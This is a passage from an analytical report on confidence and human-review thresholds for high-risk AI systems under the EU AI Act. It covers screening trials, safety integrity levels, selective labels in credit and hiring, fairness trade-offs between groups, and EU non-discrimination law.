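In the group with AI, 76 more cancers were found, with seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, and a trial of this kind can't show which.

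Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance, since the true ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a ratio of up to 1.20, so the AI arm passed. This is one of the best available examples of what Article 9(8) of the AI Act might mean by a probabilistic threshold defined beforehand, because it has a metric, a limit, a level of confidence and enough cases to test whether the limit was met.

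Unlike a usual referral threshold, the cut-off of 10 only decides which scans get a second reader, because a radiologist reads every scan. This is more cautious than letting the system clear low scores alone, which matters when a missed cancer can be fatal, and it still saved nearly half the work. However, because the trial compared only one cut-off with the old practice, it can't show whether also sending scores of 9 to two radiologists would have found more cancers, or whether the benefit came from how readers were allocated or from the marks on the images.

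Evidence like this also takes years to collect. The first women joined in April 2021, and interval cancers had to be counted over the two years after each screening. A provider that updates its model every year will never have evidence this strong for the version it is selling.

### How device law treats acceptable risk

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, sets no maximum error rate either. It requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and manufacturers must reduce them as far as possible without worsening that balance. Detecting 76 more cancers with seven more false alarms would be easy to defend under this test.

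Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a class IIa medical device by default. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body examines the manufacturer's evidence in all three classes, more thoroughly in the higher ones. After the sale, manufacturers must monitor incidents and report any statistically significant rise in those that could upset the balance of benefit and risk.

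Comparison with current practice makes this workable. Two radiologists miss one cancer in four, so screening that misses one in five would find more cancers. Article 9 of the AI Act requires an acceptable residual risk without mentioning benefits, and reading the medical test into it for every category would be risky. In screening, the same woman bears the risk and gets the benefit, whereas when a bank refuses loans by algorithm, the benefit of cheaper decisions goes mostly to the bank.

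### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who design industrial protective systems have for decades used numerical targets that get stricter as the danger grows. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high. The target is a probability of failing when needed for functions that act only occasionally, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for those that work all the time. The last column, which isn't part of the standard, gives how many failure-free tests would show with 95% confidence that a system meets the upper limit.

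| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Tests without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 |

Suppose the pressure at a gas station becomes dangerous once every five years, and the operator will accept one explosion in 10,000 years. The safety valve may then fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, which is SIL 3. This target depends on how severe an explosion would be and how often the pressure becomes dangerous. Someone has to choose the acceptable explosion rate, but applying the target doesn't require putting a price on a life.

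A safety integrity level (SIL) is hard to assign to a neural network because the failure rates behind SILs come from hardware. Valves and relays wear out more or less at random, and engineers know how often from years of records. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails whenever it receives an input it handles wrongly, so IEC 61508 mostly deals with software by prescribing how to specify, write and check it. A learned system has no complete specification to check against, and its failure rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives, which may change with the season or a new sensor.

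Testing can't supply the missing evidence at the higher safety integrity levels (SILs). To show fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, a provider would need to run the system for about 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure. Running 3,400 copies at once would shorten this to a year, but the provider would have to start again if it retrained the model. Simulated emergencies take less time, but they are useful evidence only if they resemble real ones.

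Redundancy also reduces risk less for AI models than for mechanical parts. Two independent valves that each fail once in 100 emergencies will fail together once in 10,000, but models trained on similar data make many of the same mistakes.

For these reasons, it is usually better if the safety claim does not depend on the learned component. A model can adjust the pressure in a gas network to save energy while a conventional relief valve, with its own safety integrity level (SIL), opens at a fixed limit whatever the model does. The model's errors then cost money, and engineers know how to establish the valve's failure rate.

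The design also affects the legal classification. In its draft guidelines on products, the European Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI's purpose is efficiency, but it is a safety component if its design allows a failure to lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The draft counts timing errors as failures, along with false positives and false negatives, so a correct warning that comes too late is a failure. A provider in this field therefore needs a limit on delay as well as on error.

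### When a safe state has to replace review

Suppose a robot arm moves at one metre per second and a worker steps into its path half a metre away. A supervisor cannot notice, decide and press a button in half a second, so the system has to stop the arm itself. The Commission's draft gives a safe stop under dangerous conditions as an example of a safety function. DIN's contents list for the draft oversight standard includes "safe state transition" alongside the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

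A confidence threshold can still help here. If the camera system is less than, say, 99.9% sure that the area is empty, the arm goes into a safe state by slowing down or stopping. A person then decides whether to restart it, and has time to review the case carefully because there is no deadline.

The trade-off is unnecessary stops, which increase with the number of pictures taken, just as false matches increase with the size of a database. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 864,000 a day. If the system wrongly detects a person in 0.01% of them, the arm stops about 86 times a day, and somebody will eventually tape over the sensor. Requiring detections in three pictures in a row would remove most of these stops but add 0.2 seconds, during which the arm travels another 20 centimetres. The provider has to set the confidence threshold, the delay and the speed of the arm together.

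Some systems have no safe state. Stopping a ventilator can kill the patient, and disconnecting a large part of an electricity grid can cut off the hospitals connected to it. The provider then needs a fallback that works without the model, such as fixed settings or a conventional controller, and has to test the switch to it as thoroughly as the model itself. If there is no such fallback and no time for a person to act, no referral threshold will make the system safe, and the model shouldn't have control.

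## Thresholds where the right answer is hidden or disputed: credit, hiring, education and public authority

An engineer can simulate a pressure surge to check whether a valve closes, but a bank cannot check whether it was right to refuse an applicant, because it never sees whether that person would have repaid the loan. The problem is more fundamental in hiring, education and much of public administration, where people can have every record and still disagree about whether an output was right. A provider in these fields can still calculate an error rate, but the rate may be based on the wrong people or measure agreement with somebody's opinion.

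### How refusals distort an error rate

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), whose main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge released that person. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in hiring, student placement, policing, credit and financial auditing.

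Suppose that, of the 1,000 loan applicants in the earlier example, the bank refused all 150 whom its system flagged. It now wants to test a new system on its records, which contain repayment data only for the 850 people it accepted.

| Error | Measured on the 850 accepted | True rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters missed | 18 of 30 (60%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Reliable applicants flagged | 41 of 820 (5%) | 89 of 900 (9.9%) |

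The old system had already removed the defaulters who were easy to spot, so the test contains only the difficult ones, and the new system looks far worse at catching defaulters than it is. The old system had also removed reliable applicants who look risky on paper. The new system flags many of those too, but they are missing from the test, so the measured rate of wrong flags is only half the true rate. The provider would therefore reject the new system under the earlier limits of 10% for wrong flags and 35% for missed defaulters, even though its true rates meet both.

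The bank can't even tell how accurate the old system was. All 150 refused applicants might have defaulted, or none might have, so the system's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 15.5%. More records of the same kind don't narrow that range. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that average error can't be determined without further assumptions, and neither can any difference between groups that depends on the hidden outcome.

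Standard corrections usually assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant, because a bank with a strict cut-off, for instance, has no accepted applicants who resemble the ones it refused. They suggest filling some of the gaps using cases on which experts consistently agree. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but loan officers can agree because they share a prejudice.

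Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, replaces the usual assumption with a weaker one. The provider declares a number Γ that limits how far the odds of default may differ between accepted and refused people with the same characteristics. If a share p of the accepted ones defaulted, the share among the refused ones must lie between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

For p = 20% and Γ = 2, the range is 11% to 33%. The provider can then state its error rate as a range and check whether the whole range is acceptable. But Γ has to come from outside the records, and the method works only if every type of applicant had some chance of acceptance, so it can't be used for the bank with the strict cut-off.

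The size of the distortion in practice is hard to measure because real applicants' true risks are unknown. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses simulated applicants, whose true risks are known. The typical error in a credit model's log odds was 0.20 to 0.23 on the test sample and 0.23 to 0.30 for declined applicants. An error of 0.3 can turn a true risk of 20% into an estimate of about 25%. This is a modest distortion, though real applicants may follow less regular patterns than simulated ones.

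### Credit: what can be measured, and what supervisors check

Bücker (2026) re-examines the case of a German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable*. The bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. Without assumptions about the 5,780 applicants it rejected, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7% to 61%.

Lenders try to close this gap with "reject inference", a group of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. One of these methods needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the decision to lend. An earlier analysis of the bank's data, which Bücker co-authored, had used the number of months at the current address. This played almost no part in the decision, but it hardly predicted repayment either, scoring 0.33 on a measure where the conventional minimum is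 10. Of the 13 characteristics, only the credit bureau score passed that minimum, and the bank had relied on it heavily when deciding. Bücker also found no usable characteristic in the far larger LendingClub data for 2014, which covered 1.8 million applications and 223,102 loans.

A competent lender uses whatever predicts default, so there will seldom be a predictive characteristic that the lender ignored. A provider who reports an error rate "corrected for rejected applicants" should therefore have to state the source of the information used in the correction.

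The alternative is to find out what happened. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates outcomes that exist but are hidden from the decision-maker from those that never occur after a rejection. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may know whether they repaid, though the terms of those loans were different. How much this information helps depends on which hidden outcomes are looked up. In an experiment on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. This removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity when he picked the most informative cases, and 16% when he picked at random.

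To learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, the bank has to lend to some of them. Suppose it accepts one in ten flagged applicants, chosen at random, until it has made 150 such loans, and 70 of them default. It then estimates that 47% of its flags are right, with a 95% interval from 39% to 55%. This leaves 70 people with debts they couldn't repay, so the bank should keep these loans small and choose applicants near the cut-off, where its uncertainty matters most.

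The cut-off itself usually comes from profit. If the bank earns G on a loan that is repaid and loses D on a default, lending pays when the probability of default is below

G / (G + D)

If a bank gains €1,500 from a repaid loan and loses €3,500 from a default, it breaks even at a default probability of 0.30. This calculation leaves out the costs to applicants. If wrongly refusing a reliable applicant costs that person €1,000, the cut-off rises to 0.42. If a default also costs the borrower €4,000, counting both costs lowers the cut-off to 0.25. Including applicants' costs can therefore lead to more or less lending, and a bank can't present its break-even point as a neutral fact.

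Supervisors already review such cut-offs in banks that calculate their capital from their own risk ratings. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) requires supervisors to review the bank's analysis of its approvals and its data on rejected applications, including manual decisions, cut-off points, and overrides with their justifications. The bank must set out in writing the grounds for overriding a rating and how far an override may go. It must also analyse how loans with overridden ratings performed, separately for each member of staff. The regulation does not prescribe a cut-off or a maximum override rate.

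A provider could copy much of this for the AI Act, but the figures for each officer will show when an officer is too generous, not when an officer is too cautious. An officer who overrides a flag and approves the loan will learn whether that was right, while one who overrides a good rating and refuses leaves no loan to analyse. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on lending, as quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, have a similar slant because they call for monitoring how automated decisions affect the quality of the loan portfolio, which doesn't include wrongly refused applicants.

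### Hiring: when the cut-off is the number of interviews

A recruitment system is meant to find suitable candidates, but in the test data "suitable" usually means that a past employer hired, promoted or praised the person. A system can reproduce those judgements perfectly, including the bad ones. Punzi and colleagues list questions about this that a provider should be able to answer, including how it chose the target labels for testing, who annotated the data and with what expertise, and which features it assumes predict job performance.

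In recruitment, an applicant's score may be a similarity measure or a rating from a language model. Neither is a probability, so a similarity of 0.82 doesn't mean an 82% chance of being suitable. The provider can't calibrate the score without first deciding what "suitable" means.

The decision threshold is also unusual because nobody sets it directly. If 200 people apply and the employer has time for ten interviews, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A candidate who scores 0.78 might rank fourth in one month's pool and fortieth in the next. Because the number of interviews is fixed, each unsuitable person on the shortlist keeps a suitable one off it, as long as there are at least ten suitable applicants. The employer loses an hour on a poor interview, but the person left out loses a chance at the job and will probably never know why.

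A referral threshold also does not help much here. The recruiter decides only about the ten people on the shortlist, and the other 190 may never reach a reviewer, so an override button on the shortlist does not help them.

A provider can still measure several things without knowing who would have been good at the job. It can rescore the same CVs after harmless changes, such as a new layout, and count how many of the top ten drop out. If three do, three of the ten places depend on details that shouldn't matter. Punzi and colleagues suggest ablation tests, which remove one attribute from a CV and check how the score changes. The provider can also have two recruiters assess the same applications independently, which at least shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from software.

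A deployer can sensibly review a band just below the cut-off and a random sample of the rest. In the example, a recruiter could read the applications ranked 11 to 30 and 20 of the remaining 170, without seeing the scores. If two of those 20 deserved an interview, the estimated rate would be 10%, but the 95% interval would be 3% to 30%, or 5 to 51 of the 170 applicants. After ten similar vacancies with the same result, the interval would be 7% to 15%, which is narrow enough to decide whether the ranking needs fixing.

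### Education: when examiners disagree

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), educational assessment is typically high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines when it leads to a grade or qualification, but not when it only gives students continuing feedback. A student who is wrongly failed can lose a university place, while a wrong pass mostly harms the school's reputation, except in subjects such as nursing, where it can harm patients.

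Everyone can see the essay, but two competent examiners may give it different marks. Suppose they mark 1,000 essays independently and agree on pass or fail for 900. A system that disagrees with the first examiner on 100 essays has a measured error rate of 10%, the same as the second examiner. The provider should also report how often the system contradicts both examiners when they agree, and how it marks the 100 essays on which they disagree. If it contradicts them on 40 of the 900, those are fairly clear mistakes. The 100 disputed essays have no single right answer, so a high confidence score on one of them should worry the provider.

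Disagreement between examiners can be used to set a referral threshold. Suppose the difference between two examiners' marks for the same essay has a standard deviation of 4. A single examiner's mark then has a standard deviation of 4/√2, or about 2.8, and 95% of marks fall within 5.5 of the average mark examiners would give. If the system is about as consistent as an examiner and the pass mark is 50, any essay it marks between 44.5 and 55.5 could plausibly have received the opposite result. A person should review those essays, even when the system's confidence score is high.

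The question examiners were asked also matters. *Judging facts, judging norms* compares labels that record facts with labels that record whether something breaks a rule, and warns against using factual labels to train a system that judges rule violations. For example, an examiner who records that an essay lacks a conclusion hasn't judged whether it should fail for that reason. A provider who collects thousands of these factual labels and then adds a pass mark has left out the examiner's judgement of how much each fault should count.

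Cheating detection has a worse problem, because cheating can seldom be confirmed unless the student confesses. If 20 of 1,000 students cheat and a system catches 18 of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones, about 10 of its 28 accusations are false. A disciplinary panel that relies on the flag will uphold many of those ten, and they will then appear in the records as confirmed cases. A flag should start a search for other evidence, and the provider should count only cases settled by such evidence.

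### Public authorities: when the records reflect earlier decisions

Benefits offices, police forces and immigration authorities partly create the data they learn from. Suppose two districts each have 2,000 benefit claimants, 5% of whom commit fraud. Inspectors check 20% of claimants in the first district and 5% in the second, so they find about 20 cases in the first and 5 in the second. A model trained on these findings will rate people in the first district as four times as risky, inspectors will go there more often, and the next set of records will seem to confirm the rating. Police stops create the same problem, because officers learn what a driver was carrying only if they search the car. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* treats this as a selection problem in the data.

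Adding more data can make this problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common view that a risk model should use all the available data. If a model learns to predict arrests but the authority cares about crimes, adding a person's neighbourhood may make the model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crimes. The provider's test wouldn't reveal the decline because it also checks predictions against arrests.

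D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data were collected under the decision system that the AI is supposed to improve. *The Selective Labels Problem* partly solves this problem by using differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict one releases 80. Researchers know the outcomes for the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, and they let the model choose ten of them to detain. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 fail to return to court with how many of the strict judge's 80 do. A bank could do the same with its loan officers. The method can't assess how the model treats people whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

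The share of asylum refusals that courts overturn is some evidence of how often refusals are wrong, but it covers only people who managed to appeal. If someone is wrongly refused and sent back to danger, that error may never appear in any statistic.

Sometimes the outcome is visible, but the decision has affected it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices asked each unemployed person 24 questions, and software used the scored answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined the help on offer. People whom the software rated as furthest from employment were given the third profile, which offered access to the least help. If few of them found work, the score might have been right or they might have received too little help, and it is impossible to tell which from the records.

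A caseworker was present for every decision and could change the profile the software assigned, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, caseworkers did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. A questionnaire with fixed scoring might not count as AI under the Act, but the same problem would arise with a system that learned its weights from data. To test whether such profiles are right, an authority could give a random group of people in the third profile the help reserved for the second and see how many find work.

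### Should confidence alone trigger review?

A deployer could have people review the system's low-confidence outputs, or every output that goes against someone, whatever the confidence level. These rules create very different workloads and protect different people.

The first argument for using confidence to decide which outputs a person reviews is that it saves staff time. In the recruitment example, 190 of 200 outputs are adverse, and an employer who has to read all 190 carefully gains little from the software. Reviewers with too many files will skim them. A rule that covers only adverse outputs also misses errors in the person's favour, such as approving a loan the borrower can't repay. When police use a system to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of violence, the dangerous error is a score that understates the risk.

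The argument for reviewing every adverse output is that confidence scores are least trustworthy where the deployer would rely on them to skip review. A bank can check its confident approvals against repayment, but it has no comparable data on its confident refusals. A score of 0.95 for "will default" is extrapolated from people the bank was willing to lend to, so nobody knows whether it is calibrated, and a referral threshold based on it has no measured error rate. In grading and hiring, the score at best predicts what an examiner or recruiter would have said.

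Human review also produces feedback that automatic refusals don't. If an officer approves some flagged applicants, the bank can learn something about how accurate its flags are from whether those applicants repay, although they aren't a random sample of everyone flagged.

Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which Lawplayer reproduces, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their personal data. They can request an explanation, give their own point of view and ask for a review. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives 20 November 2026 as the implementation date. The right applies regardless of the system's confidence. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which mattered in the SCHUFA case, it also covers decisions that are only partly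 automated. But it helps only people who ask, and someone who was refused credit because the software misread a payslip may not know they have a reason to ask.

Reviewing more cases often costs little. In the earlier example, officers review only the 60 flagged applicants closest to the cut-off. Reviewing the other 90 as well, at 20 minutes and €20 each, would take 30 hours and cost €1,800. If 20 of them would have repaid and the officers recognise half, the bank prevents ten wrong refusals for €180 each. The bank can't know in advance how many of the 90 would have repaid, which is another reason to review them.

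For credit, benefits, failing grades and asylum, the better default is for a person to review every adverse output before it takes effect. The system's confidence scores are still useful for deciding which files need a second reviewer or more time, and for identifying doubtful approvals that could harm the person approved. Full review isn't realistic in large-scale hiring, where the best substitute is to review candidates in the band below the cut-off, plus a random sample. This assumes that reviewers catch errors, which depends on how they work.

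The rule also needs a definition of "adverse". A smaller loan, a higher interest rate or a place in the third profile can hurt someone without a refusal. A workable test is whether the person gets less than they applied for or, if they didn't apply for anything, less than they would have had without the system's output. The provider should put the definition in the instructions for use. Otherwise, a deployer with a backlog can reduce its workload by relabelling refusals.

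### Suitable triggers by category of use

The table below synthesizes the arguments in this section and the preceding one. The Act prescribes the two-person check for remote biometric identification, but nothing else in the table is a legal requirement. The first eight rows cover the areas in Annex III, and the last covers regulated products under Annex I.

| Category of use | Worse error | Can anyone learn the truth? | Reversible? | Suitable trigger for review |
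|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Disputed in police searches; accepting an impostor at a border or door | Often, if an investigation settles who it was | Only partly after an arrest | Every match, by two people for remote identification unless the law waives this |
| Critical infrastructure | Failing to act on a real danger | Usually at once, but dangerous events are rare | A shutdown is, an explosion isn't | Alarm limits if there is time to react; otherwise an automatic safe state, with review before restarting |
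| Education and vocational training | Wrongly failing, rejecting or accusing a student | Examiners disagree; cheating is seldom proved | A grade is, a lost year isn't | Every fail, rejection or accusation, and every mark close to a grade boundary |
| Employment | Wrongly rejecting or dismissing someone | Hardly ever for rejected candidates | Rarely, once someone else has the job | A band below the interview cut-off and a random sample of the rest; every proposed dismissal or sanction |
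| Essential services and benefits | Usually a wrong refusal; in emergency triage, underrating the danger | Hidden for refused borrowers; partly known for benefits | Back payments are possible, a lost home may be gone | Every refusal or reduction, and doubtful approvals that could harm the person; in triage, every low-priority rating that is uncertain |
| Law enforcement | Suspecting an innocent person; for possible victims, missing a real threat | Distorted by where police looked before | Only partly | Every output that would lead to action against someone, and every low-risk rating of a possible victim |
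| Migration, asylum and border control | Wrongly refusing protection | Rarely, and mostly through appeals | Often not | Every negative output, with a full human assessment |
| Justice and democratic processes | Misleading a court about facts or law | Partly, through appeals; often disputed | Partly, but not time spent in prison | Every output on which a court intends to rely |
| Regulated products | Usually missing a danger or a disease | Usually, though sometimes after years | Often not | Low confidence or an unfamiliar input if there is time for review; otherwise a safe state or a fallback without the model |

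## Why one threshold works differently across groups and over time

The error rates a provider reports for a threshold in the instructions for use are averages over one set of test cases. The same threshold can produce very different error rates for women and men, or for this year's applicants and next year's. Better data can remove some of these differences, but others are a mathematical consequence of applying one threshold to different populations.

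### Fairness measures that conflict

The arithmetic became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how both claims can be true.

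Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who are true cases, such as people who would default on a loan. Let PPV be the share of flags that are correct, and FNR and FPR the false negative and false positive rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is not, FPR has to differ. Take two groups of 3,000 loan applicants, and a system that catches 80% of defaulters in each and is right in 75% of its flags:

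| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 600 (20%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| Defaulters flagged | 480 (80%) | 960 (80%) |
| All flags | 640 | 1,280 |
| Flags that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| Reliable applicants flagged | 160 of 2,400 (6.7%) | 320 of 1,800 (17.8%) |

A reliable applicant in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A. Suppose the provider improves the model for group B until its false positive rate is also 6.7%, while still flagging 80% of defaulters. Then 89% of the flags in group B are correct, compared with 75% in group A, so a flag no longer indicates the same probability of default in both groups.

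Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They want scores to be calibrated within each group. They also want true cases to have the same average score x in both groups, and everyone else to have the same average score y. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases, so

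px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless the system is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0. A system can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof also applies to scores that people assign.

When base rates differ, neither a single threshold nor a separate one for each group can make every error measure equal across groups. The provider has to choose which measure matters most. Applicants who would repay a loan care about the false positive rate, while a loan officer needs a flag to indicate the same likelihood of default in every group.

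Some gaps in error rates may still be avoidable. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If flags were equally reliable and miss rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate under the equation would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants. A single threshold tends to have this effect, since more of the higher-risk group's scores lie above it. The recorded base rates may also be wrong if police look harder for crime in some places than in others.

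Even when scores are calibrated, flags can be more reliable for one group than for another. If the threshold is 0.3 and most flagged people score about 0.35 in one group and 0.7 in the other, flags will be right about twice as often in the second group.

### When referral widens the gap

Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer can widen the gap between groups, even though it seems to protect the group for which the system works worst. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five image and text datasets in which models are known to learn misleading shortcuts. In one, a model detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a tube, so the model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may still be waiting for treatment.

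Average accuracy rose on all five datasets when the model handled only its more confident cases. On a language task, having the model handle only the half of cases it was most confident about, rather than all of them, raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On a task that involved recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell as the model referred more cases.

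Each output can be plotted as a point on a line, with confident correct answers far to the right and confident mistakes far to the left. Referral removes the points near the middle, where confidence is lowest. If a group's points form a bell-shaped curve centred on the left, mistakes make up a larger share of the points that remain. Jones and colleagues prove this for a broad family of symmetric curves when the model is wrong more than half the time. Even a group for which the model is usually right can benefit less from referral than other groups if the model makes many confident mistakes on it.

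These datasets are unusually difficult because the researchers chose them for their shortcuts. The groups also depend partly on the right answer, as in "fluid but no tube", so nobody can identify their members while the system is in use. Even so, a provider who sees the average error rate fall after adding a referral threshold needs to check each group separately.

Referral rates can also differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly and refer about 20% of predictions. The rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%, but rates ranged from 15% to 18% in school years 5 to 8 and from 22% to 29% in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes the difference between year groups to differences in difficulty and doesn't consider it unfair. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*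 (2026), by contrast, finds that confidence thresholds have a disparate impact on small subgroups. Its own system abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible predictions.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that being referred to a human more often can be a disadvantage. The paper analyses systems that withhold uncertain predictions and leave a person to decide unaided. Loan applicants from groups with little data then wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The paper concludes that such a threshold could be unlawful indirect discrimination under UK law, meaning a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. It favours showing the prediction with a warning, but leaves open whether that improves decisions.

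Referral to human review gives an applicant a safeguard if it replaces an automatic refusal, but only causes a delay if the system would have approved them. Providers should therefore report each group's referral rate separately for favourable and adverse outputs.

### Correcting scores and thresholds by group

The first remedy is to make the model work better for the group it serves worst. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise error in whichever group had the highest error, instead of minimising the average error. Referral then improved accuracy in every group, at similar rates. This method needs group labels during training, but not once the system is in use.

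Suppose a model gives 1,000 outputs a confidence of 0.90. The 900 that concern a large group are right 92% of the time, and the 100 that concern a small group are right only 72% of the time. Overall, 90% are right, so the scores look perfectly calibrated. But if only outputs below 0.90 go to a reviewer, the reviewer sees none of the small group's 28 errors. If the model can't be improved enough, the provider can correct its scores.

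Calibrating separately for the small group would fix this, but people belong to many groups at once. Scores can be right for women and for older people, yet wrong for older women. A technique called multicalibration deals with overlapping groups step by step:

1. The provider lists the groups it wants to protect, including overlaps.
2. It searches for a group and a range of scores where the average score differs from the observed frequency by more than a chosen tolerance.
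3. It shifts those scores by the difference.
4. It repeats the search, because a correction for one group can upset another, and stops when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

The process has to end because each correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. If the affected cases make up a share s of the data and the gap is g, the correction lowers the score by sg². But multicalibration doesn't resolve the conflict between fairness measures, because scores that mean the same thing in every group still produce unequal error rates when base rates differ.

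A more direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the example, the provider could raise the small group's referral threshold until the error rate among that group's unreferred cases falls below the cap used for everyone else. To guarantee the cap for each group, the provider could run Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure separately on each group's test cases.

Small samples limit all these methods. Two sexes, five age bands and six regions of origin make 60 combinations. Establishing an error rate below 1% takes 299 error-free test cases for just one combination. To establish it for all 60, with a 5% chance of being wrong about any of them, a provider needs 706 error-free cases in each, or more than 42,000 in total. Most providers will have to test fewer groups or accept a higher error limit, and should state which they chose.

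### Equal treatment law

A separate threshold for women or an ethnic group openly uses a protected characteristic. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that this is normally direct discrimination, whatever the intention, and that EU law allows it only in a few exceptional cases. In *Test-Achats*, the Court of Justice struck down insurers' use of gender to calculate risks and prices.

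Weerts and colleagues compare group-specific decision thresholds with job quotas. In *Kalanke* and *Marschall*, the Court accepted only flexible quotas. It upheld the quota in *Marschall* because a man could still get the promotion if reasons specific to him tipped the balance in his favour. A threshold that software applies automatically has no such exception. Sargeant and colleagues list group-specific thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives under UK law, but an EU provider shouldn't assume that a court would agree.

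According to Weerts and colleagues, the Court requires that the disadvantaged group get the advantages the favoured group has, so making the favoured group worse off is not a solution either. In the loan example, the provider would be doing this if it matched the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 17.8% of reliable applicants in both groups.

A provider setting a referral threshold has a safer option, which is to calculate the threshold each group needs and apply the strictest one to everybody. This leads to more reviews, but the system can run without data on each applicant's group. It doesn't work for a decision threshold, because a stricter threshold for everyone means more refusals or more missed defaulters.

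*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) finds that EU courts decide case by case what counts as a "particular disadvantage", with no fixed threshold, so a provider can't look up how large a gap between groups the law permits. In *Moreno*, it was enough that 80% of the people affected were women. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for compensation, and the Court didn't think the women's share was considerably smaller.

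In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) finds that the AI Act's rules on bias mainly concern the data that go into a system. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias in training, validation and test data and to mitigate it, but no article requires equal error rates across groups. General equality law therefore still governs the outcomes.

### Sensitive data under the amended Act

To measure errors by ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, a provider needs data that the GDPR specially protects. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so providers have less excuse for not testing for errors by sex or age. The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. In 2026 the European Union moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other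 AI. According to the National Law Review, data protection authorities had asked the legislators to allow such processing only where strictly necessary and within clear limits.

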